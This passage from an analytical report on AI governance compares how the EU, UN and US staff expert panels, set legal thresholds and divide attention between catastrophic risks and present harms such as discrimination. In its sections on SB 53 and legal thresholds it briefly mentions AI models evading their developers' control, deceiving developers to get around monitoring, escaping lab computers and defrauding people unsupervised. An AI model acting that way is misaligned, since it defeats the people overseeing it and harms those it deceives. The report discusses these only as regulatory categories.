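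The UN recruited more broadly. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, it invited experts in core AI fields, including safety, in applications such as health and climate, and in ethics, governance and risk assessment. The panel has few members from either camp. Going by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, only Bengio works mainly on catastrophic risk. Six have jobs or fields within the present-harm agenda, including Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online, and Rita Orji, who works on equitable AI. Four more describe their work in terms that could fit either agenda, such as "responsible AI". The other 29 include a space physicist, a specialist in coastal mapping and several experts in machine learning.

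Relying on short biographies can make the count too high or too low. Andrei Neznamov is among the six because he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, but he also works for Sberbank, a large bank that develops AI. Hoda Heidari is known for research on algorithmic fairness, but she is not among the six because her entry gives only her departments at Carnegie Mellon University. Removing him and adding her would leave the total at six.

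Unlike the EU, the UN also appointed company employees. Four of its 40 appointees work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta or Salesforce. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who campaigns for press freedom and human rights. Appointing two chairs was a simple way to share a scarce position between the two agendas.

Neither agenda got anything comparable on the American task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies four members of the "Super Intelligence Force", all federal officials: Clayton, who leads it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the manifesto that named both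 camps as enemies.

Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its members might therefore hear from both a civil rights group and a group that campaigns against human extinction. But the people consulted can only answer members' questions, and they are not present when the members decide what to recommend.

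### Model tests, threat models and testimony

Who sits on a panel also affects which evidence it believes. In facial recognition, for example, different questions require different methods. Suppose engineers find that a program wrongly matches one pair of photos in 100,000. Police who search a database of 10 million photos will then get about 100 wrong matches per search. A laboratory test can measure the error rate, but not what a detective does with the matches. For that, a researcher has to read case files or spend time in police stations. To learn how an arrest affects an innocent person, somebody has to ask the people who were arrested.

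An AI-assisted epidemic hasn't happened, so nobody can testify about one. Researchers who study such risks write threat models, which set out step by step how a disaster could happen, and then test whether AI makes a step easier. In an "uplift" study, they give two groups the same task and let only one use AI. If 5 of 50 beginners complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 15 of 50 complete it with AI, the tool has tripled the success rate. The study doesn't test whether any of the 15 could obtain a dangerous virus or would want to obtain one.

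A panel's standard of proof can determine its conclusion before it looks at the evidence. If the panel requires documented victims, it will see no reason to worry about AI-designed pathogens until after the first attack. Members who accept only controlled tests of models will learn little about a detective who treats a computer's guess as proof.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied one of the two camps in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). By "epistemic culture" they mean the habits through which a community decides what it knows. They examined four parts of this culture in the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and cash-prize competitions. In their account, these reinforce each other. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take career advice from people who believe it, and then do research that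 the same community funds and judges. Members go on to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach governments by several routes.

If that is right, several advisers from different institutions may be less independent than they look. Ten people who each put the chance of a disaster at 10% give a government much weaker evidence if they all got the figure from the same forum, because their agreement then mainly reflects the forum's views.

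But most academic fields work in a similar way. Algorithmic fairness researchers also train each other's students, review each other's papers and meet at their own conferences. Ahmed and colleagues give officials a good reason to ask where a claim came from, but a community's habits can't show that its claims are false. An adviser with no connection to the forums could repeat the uplift study and get the same result.

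*Studying People to Study AI*, an August 2026 study of expert opinion, measured some of these differences in standards. The researchers surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked participants how useful various methods would be for investigating four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. The methods included some with human subjects, such as trying out a safeguard with real users, and some without, such as an automated test of a model.

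For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points more useful than the others. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and it fell by a further 0.33 points for future risks. These estimates imply that technical researchers have almost no preference, about 0.09 points, when the risk is serious but in the future. This is partly reasonable, since user studies can't test a risk such as human extinction. But technical researchers also had a weaker preference than sociotechnical researchers when the risk was current and user studies were possible.

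Some of the interviews suggest prejudice as well as principle. A technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher in effect answered this doubt by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good. Ten interviews may reveal a cause of harm that no test was designed to detect, such as applicants being unable to find out how to appeal, but they can't establish whether this happens to 1% of applicants or 20%.

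The split only partly followed camps, though. One of the sharpest attacks on automated tests came from a technical researcher in industry, who complained that colleagues invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness. A governance expert called existing trials of how people work with AI badly designed and uncontrolled. Of the 93 people surveyed, 77 identified with more than one area of research.

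The cost of research influences what a panel gets to read. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Advisers who judge a question by how much evidence has been published would unintentionally favour whatever is cheap to study.

*Studying People to Study AI* recommends that expert panels, advisory boards and parliamentary hearings be required to include a range of disciplines and methods, and that they treat people's experience of harm as evidence. It also warns against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human subjects to make weak work look well grounded. A panel could make the same mistake by hearing briefly from one victim and then returning to the conclusions it had already prepared.

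The six researchers behind the recommendation have a stake in it, since they disclose that they all have experience in human research. They recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and the people who volunteered for interviews probably liked human methods more than average. The researchers reason that a more representative sample would have included more sceptics and so shown an even bigger divide, which is plausible but untested.

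### Who writes papers with whom

Advisers from both fields might find it easier to judge each other's evidence if they had worked together before. *Mind the Gap!* suggests that few have. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and had a language model discard papers whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers. About 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

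They then drew a network linking any two people who had co-written a paper, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. By their measure, 83.1% of these collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Their separate results for each field imply that, out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, around half of the links would have crossed.

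Those three groups of links add up to 100%, which leaves none for authors who wrote about both subjects. But these authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network, which covers those who published more than once. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one field. So the result shows that researchers strongly prefer partners from their own field, but it doesn't show that four in five stick to a single subject.

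Roytburg and Miller also report that links between the fields depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors, or roughly 230 people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.

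When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 86.4% of the chains still ran through the top 5%. A few prolific authors hold most scientific networks together, and this one would depend on them almost as heavily if safety and ethics were not divided. That dependence is therefore weak evidence of a fragile link between two hostile groups.

The distance between the fields is also modest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports how often two researchers were connected by a chain of at most five links. This was true of 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. The share was 23.6% for two safety researchers but only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to connect to someone in safety than to someone else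 in ethics. Part of the apparent divide between the fields may be due to ethics research being scattered into small groups.

The fields in this analysis don't quite match the two policy agendas either. One example of safety research in the language model's instructions was a new method for making models less likely to produce harmful content. An engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting ethnic minorities could therefore count as a safety researcher. Because the analysis covers only the 12 conferences, it also leaves out law journals, sociology books and policy reports, where much of the work on present harms appears.

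A government can still learn something useful about appointments from co-authorship, because officials often ask experts to recommend other experts, and people tend to recommend those they have worked with. If 83% of working relationships stay within one field, a minister who starts with three safety researchers and asks each for two names may well end up with nine safety researchers. An open call for applicants reduces this problem, but people still hear about calls from colleagues and ask those colleagues for references.

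The EU's scientific panel shows traces of such networks. Ten of its 60 members are affiliated with ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers. The University of Cambridge counts five current or former members of a single research centre on the panel, including the chair, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of three researchers. But strong institutes produce strong candidates, so a fair competition could yield the same numbers. Determining whether networks influenced the selection would require knowing who applied and was rejected.

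Co-authorship records also can't predict how people will behave on a panel together. Scientists who have never published together may have read each other's work for years, and former co-authors may now dislike each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's separate study found little deep engagement between the fields. Because it examined the papers' contents rather than who wrote them, it offers some independent support for the idea of a divide, but no evidence about appointments.

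### When a question needs specialists

Some supporters of specialised panels would say that this counting misses the point. If the Commission wants to know whether a new model can help a beginner grow a virus, it needs people who understand viruses and people who know how to test models. A balanced panel in which half the members study hiring discrimination would have half as many people able to answer. Before the EU appointed its panel, a commentator in Tech Policy Press thought that even national quotas were a mistake. The commentator wanted world-renowned experts on general-purpose AI, and above all independent evaluators experienced in finding out what models can do, who could check the companies' claims.

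The Commission seems to have followed some of this advice, although it capped each country at three members. Matthias Samwald, for example, helped lead the work on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, according to MedUni Vienna. He will know which of the code's promises companies found hardest to keep, so replacing him for the sake of balance with someone who had never read the code would have helped no one.

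This defence applies equally to the present-harm agenda. A panel on police use of facial recognition would need people who know how detectives work, how courts treat a match and what happened to people the police wrongly arrested. An expert on rogue AI agents would have little to contribute. Someone who accepts specialised panels for biological weapons should accept them for policing too, and should ask whether governments have set them up.

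Choosing advisers for their technical expertise works less well when a panel has to choose between subjects. Specialists can judge whether a model could help a beginner grow a virus, but they have no special authority on whether officials should spend the next six months on viruses or on biased welfare software, which is partly a question of values. The EU's panel could easily face such choices, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security. If most members can measure only some of these harms, they may end up ranking the risks by what they can measure.

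The EU's advisory forum could correct for this, but its members have less power to raise a subject themselves than members of the scientific panel do. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a risk if a majority of its members agree, which means a member who learns of a dangerous model needs the support of 30 colleagues. A third of the panel, or 20 people, can ask for information from a developer, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. The forum gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the member states' AI Board requests them, according to the European Commission, so a member who learns of a discriminatory model may have to wait for a request.

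## Which harms set legal thresholds and institutional mandates

Advice about a dangerous or discriminatory model changes little unless officials have the legal power to act on it. Legislators limit that power with thresholds, which usually take one of three forms. A computing-power threshold depends on how many calculations a developer used to train a model. A damage threshold depends on how many people a system might kill or injure, or how much property it might destroy. A use threshold depends on what someone does with the system, such as choosing which job applicants to interview.

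Computing power is a convenient basis for a legal threshold because developers know how much they used before they release a model, and small companies can tell in advance that a law doesn't cover them. But it only roughly indicates what a model can do, and it doesn't show how people will use the model. If a program that sorts job applications took 10²⁰ operations to train, it would be at a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws on frontier models. Those laws would not cover the program even if it rejected every woman who applied.

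Strong models can fall below the limit too. The Chinese model R1 rivalled some of the most advanced systems when DeepSeek released it in early 2025. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) notes that, by DeepSeek's own account, R1 had used too little computing power to reach the EU's lower limit of 10²⁵. As computing gets cheaper, the same limit also covers models that are no longer exceptional. The experts who drafted the EU's code for the most advanced models had expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies. They warned in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

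Damage thresholds can apply to technology of any size, but they can miss harm spread across many small incidents. California's law concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A medical chatbot that seriously injured one person a week would injure 52 people in a year without causing an incident of that size.

A legal threshold based on how an AI system is used needs no minimum number of victims, so it can apply even if only one job applicant is wronged. But legislators have to name the uses in advance. A list limited to hiring, lending and policing would not cover an AI agent that broke out of a laboratory's computers.

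### Thresholds in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed that year, set thresholds for both computing power and damage. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised models. The bill left "mass casualties" undefined and also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. A developer would have needed the ability to shut its model down, a yearly outside audit, and good reason to think the model safe enough to release.

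Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's law, which depends on the business sector or application rather than the model's complexity. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Governor Gavin Newsom objected when he vetoed the bill that it would miss small models in risky settings and burden large models in harmless ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and no test of how risky the setting is. His objection applies to both, but SB 53 requires much less of developers.

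SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

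- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. If they don't, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties and don't appear in the penalty clause.

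The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which are far smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person is hurt, it must tell the state within 15 days. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The list of critical safety incidents doesn't include discrimination, however many people it affects.

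New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same thresholds as California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, so the final law covers somewhat smaller disasters. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

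The EU's AI Act has a high-risk track and a separate track for general-purpose models. Duties on the high-risk track depend mainly on use, and the listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and many kinds of policing. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations to help identify general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line, for example because it has a great many users.

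| Law | Status in December 2026 | What brings a system under the law | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage; comparable harms to public safety |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from three kinds of conduct |
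| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society; no minimum figure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Main duties postponed | Use in a listed area, such as hiring | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights; no minimum figure |

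### A hiring error worth $1.2 billion

Much depends on the wording. In a hypothetical case, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200,000 people, and each loses $6,000 in wages before finding another job. The total loss is $1.2 billion, above SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

For SB 53 to apply, the tool must first involve a "frontier model". A small program that the vendor trained itself doesn't qualify, however large the loss. Suppose instead that the tool runs on a frontier model whose judgements caused the rejections.

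Nobody died or was seriously injured, so the loss would have to count as "damage to, or loss of, property". SB 53 defines property only as tangible or intangible property. The law expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares but doesn't mention wages, so it's unclear whether property includes wages from a job that someone never had. A court could easily decide that an applicant had only a hope of being hired and so lost no property.

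The loss must also come from a "single incident". If one faulty update caused every rejection, a lawyer could argue that the rejections were one incident. But if 200 employers each rejected 1,000 people over a year, a court might count 200 incidents of $6 million each.

Even if a court accepted all of this, the case would fail because the conduct isn't on SB 53's list. Rejecting a job applicant doesn't help anyone make a weapon, and it isn't a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. A tool that sorts applications as its user asked hasn't evaded anyone's control either. The hiring error therefore wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under the law even if it caused a $100 billion loss.

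The result could reverse if the same system, with no human supervising it, had instead tricked 200,000 applicants into paying $6,000 each for jobs that didn't exist. The number of victims and the total loss would be the same, but the money is clearly property, and the conduct would be theft by false pretense if a person did it. The scheme would meet the definition if a court treated it as a single incident.

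SB 1047 would probably also have excluded the hiring error, despite its lower threshold of $500 million. Its clause on poorly supervised models applied only to conduct that would be a crime under the state's Penal Code, and its catch-all covered only harms to public safety and security. The EU's high-risk track would cover the tool because employers use it to choose staff, whatever the size of the losses.

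The applicants lose less by being left out of SB 53 than it may seem, because the law mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, and its penalties go to the state. An applicant who lost a job because of race or sex would do better to sue under employment discrimination law, which has no billion-dollar minimum. But if the tool misread dates on CVs equally often for every group, discrimination law might not help either.

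### The dispute over the EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models define systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights, so they could have covered both discrimination and catastrophe. The details depended on a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented.

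The drafters changed their minds several times about which risks every developer of such a model must assess. The third draft, of March 2025, made four compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported. The optional list also included privacy, the environment, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

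The drafters reasoned that other laws dealt with these risks better, and that they arose more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. They also wanted compliance to be as easy as possible, so they built on safety plans many companies already had. Their legal argument was that the act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weak model can also produce racist output, so on this reading racism usually isn't a systemic risk.

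The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reviewed each of the other laws in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the EU's rules for online platforms require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's competition rules for the largest platforms don't require any assessment of fundamental rights, and regulators were still working out how data protection law applied to AI models. The AI Act's own high-risk rules apply to finished systems, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to correct a bias inside that model.

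CDT also disputed that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research on African American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds in the newest models, at least one kind of discrimination gets worse as capabilities improve, and the drafters' own test might cover it.

Later that month, a coalition objected in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that several companies' safety plans, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias, and that a code built on those plans would leave it out too. The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ECNL, but also The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on risks from advanced AI. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act argued in a separate letter that a model's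 wide use could make a risk systemic.

The definition's wording partly supports each side. "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk itself, while "reach" appears later, as one way the risk can have a significant impact. On a literal reading, wide use alone isn't enough, which favours the drafters. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and the act's introductory recitals give bias and discrimination as examples. If discrimination could never qualify, those words would be pointless.

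Some critics wanted the compulsory list of risks to be shorter or different. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that the choice of risks would keep smaller developers and researchers from building the technology. The company hosts open models, so it had a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but a small team could still struggle to test for nuclear risks and loss of control.

The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) kept the four compulsory risks and strengthened the treatment of the others. It requires developers to list further risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. Developers must then examine each risk and decide whether it is systemic.

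Two risks in the same model can therefore require different amounts of work. A developer must analyse loss of control even if it considers the danger remote. It must put discrimination on its initial list, but it can drop it if it concludes that the problem isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. An older model that discriminates against job applicants just as much would support that conclusion. If discrimination stays on the list, the developer must analyse it and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as it must for loss of control.

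This was a partial concession, since the third draft had let developers choose whether to consider rights. WITNESS still complained in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the private sector's interests had come before civil society's requests for stronger rights protections. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had also suspected corporate pressure, reporting that a participant at a drafting workshop had spoken of reducing demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. But one remark can't show how much such pressure mattered, and the drafters' legal argument could have led them to the same list without it.

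The drafters kept defending their reading after they had finished, asking the Commission in a statement to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. At least three of the nine, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, later joined the EU's scientific panel, so people who helped write the compulsory list now advise on the models it covers. Lazaro Cabrera, who opposed them in the dispute, now co-chairs the advisory forum.

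### What the safety institutes study

Governments also choose between harms when they tell a research institute what to study. In 2023 Rishi Sunak said that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would examine every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

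In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replied ten days later that the institute had never centred on bias and that the department handled it elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). If the institute had done little on bias, renaming it took few researchers away from the subject. But the government did withdraw Sunak's promise with the change, and a programme that supports selected projects is a poor substitute for a permanent team that can test new models as they appear.

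The institute still covered some present harms. Its new criminal misuse team would work on child sexual abuse images, and its remit included fraud. Both already have many victims. The government had separated crime and national security from questions of fairness, rather than present harms from future ones. Some critics also had concerns other than bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on the new partnership with the military's research laboratory and warned that the most advanced models had security weaknesses of their own.

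The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The old institute's mandate had extended to privacy and workforce skills. The department's examples did not include loss of control, so people worried about that risk had reason to be uneasy too. Kyle, by contrast, had told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

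The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, also became narrower. The January 2025 edition listed biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent among the well-established harms. The coalition quoted that passage to argue against the EU's drafters. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy and the environment, but it kept one on jobs, so it still covered more than catastrophic risks. The UN's scientific panel has a broader remit and could take up the subjects that the report dropped.

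### Separate laws as a division of labour

Supporters of narrow laws and institutes can defend them, like specialised panels, as a division of labour. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, so a law on catastrophic risk fills a gap in the American system.

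Laws based on use also leave gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A law on hiring or lending could not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, because there are no applicants or borrowers. Anyone who thinks loss of control is a serious danger therefore has a good reason to want a separate law.

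The defence works only if another law covers the harm that the first one leaves out. Discrimination law covers an applicant rejected because of race, but there may be no law covering an applicant whose CV the software misread. A legislature that relies on a division of labour should be able to name the law and the official responsible for each harm it excludes. Kyle named two programmes, which is more specific than a general assurance but does not create a legal duty.

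Whoever is responsible for a harm must be able to fix it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains them. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model and finds that the model marks down applicants who write in a particular dialect. The company can warn employers, add a filter or look for another model, but it can't retrain this one. The developer could retrain it, but may have decided under the EU's code that the bias wasn't a systemic risk. CDT's objection is strongest here, because the duty falls on the company with less control over the cause.

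Developers could reduce this problem by telling their customers about the biases they find. CDT complained that the third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data but not to share this with companies building on the model. With that information, the small company could at least have chosen a different model before 200,000 people applied.

The separate laws also need to apply at the same time. The EU began applying its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 but has postponed the main duties for hiring tools until December 2027. In July 2025, the drafters couldn't have known about the postponement. But until December 2027, a developer that drops discrimination from its list leaves that harm to high-risk rules that employers and their suppliers don't yet have to follow.

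## How attention, money and enforcement staff are divided

The EU's rules for frontier models now apply, but its main rules for hiring tools do not yet. If officials moved time, money or staff from hiring tools to frontier models, then work on frontier models set back work on discrimination. But the hiring rules could also be late for unrelated reasons, in which case present-harm advocates would have a complaint against whoever caused the delay, not against advocates of frontier-model rules.

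### The distraction argument

The distraction argument holds that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. The editors of *Nature* made it in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A committee of Britain's House of Lords thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the distraction leads officials to spend time and money on safeguards that nobody can design until the dangerous machine exists, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

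Industry executives have also used this argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta had an obvious interest in making this argument because it develops advanced models.

Attention is limited, but that alone doesn't make the distraction argument true. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Catastrophic risk then becomes a popular subject, and the committee holds eight hearings on AI, four on each agenda. Present harms now have only half of the AI hearings, but they get as much time as before. The extra hearings replaced hearings on something else, perhaps broadband. If the committee had kept to four AI hearings and split them evenly, present harms would have lost two. The distraction argument predicts that present harms will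 lose hearings in this way, and only evidence can show whether it happens.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for such a loss in public opinion. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

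As one would expect, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
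| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is statistically significant. The P value for the one decrease, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, was 0.001 too high to be significant. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this decrease, so it may have been chance. But half of the May participants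 were British and all of the June participants were American, so the results don't exclude a small effect in Britain.

The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi correctly write in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. The participants also read only five headlines, while a newspaper reader might see hundreds in a year. And they could rate both kinds of risk highly, because raising one rating didn't require lowering the other. A harder test would ask each person to divide 100 points between the two.

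A much smaller survey, a course project with 82 respondents, had similar results. People who were more concerned about AI safety also tended to be more concerned about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). Respondents who answered the safety questions first were more supportive of policy on bias (β = 0.23), while answering the bias questions first had no significant effect on views about safety. The survey made six comparisons, testing each direction for effects on how serious people thought the problem was, their support for policy and their support for research funding. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The survey is therefore a further reason to doubt that concern about safety reduces concern about bias, but poor evidence that such concern increases support for policy on bias.

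### What happened after spring 2023

An AI governance researcher who leans towards the catastrophic-risk camp compared attention to each kind of harm before and after the pause letter and the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 standard deviations, a unit based on how much a figure normally varies. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 and for "copyright" by 1.3, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Several well-known critics of the industry, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

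Interest in AI was growing overall, however, so these topics might have risen even faster without the warnings. The researcher tried to correct for this with a statistical model that separated interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches for existential risk lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researcher named copyright as the one possible exception among the present harms, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell by about 0.1, and the margin of error, from 0.02 to 0.24, also excludes zero. The decrease is small, and the researcher acknowledged that other news could have moved both kinds of search at once.

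The comparison also covered policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction made officials ignore AI's other harms. The bills are weaker evidence than the order, because a member of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone else working on it.

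Time was more limited at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The researcher accepted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms. The British organisers may have been dividing the work, since they had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. But that still left only one risk roundtable for discussing civil rights concerns such as welfare algorithms with ministers.

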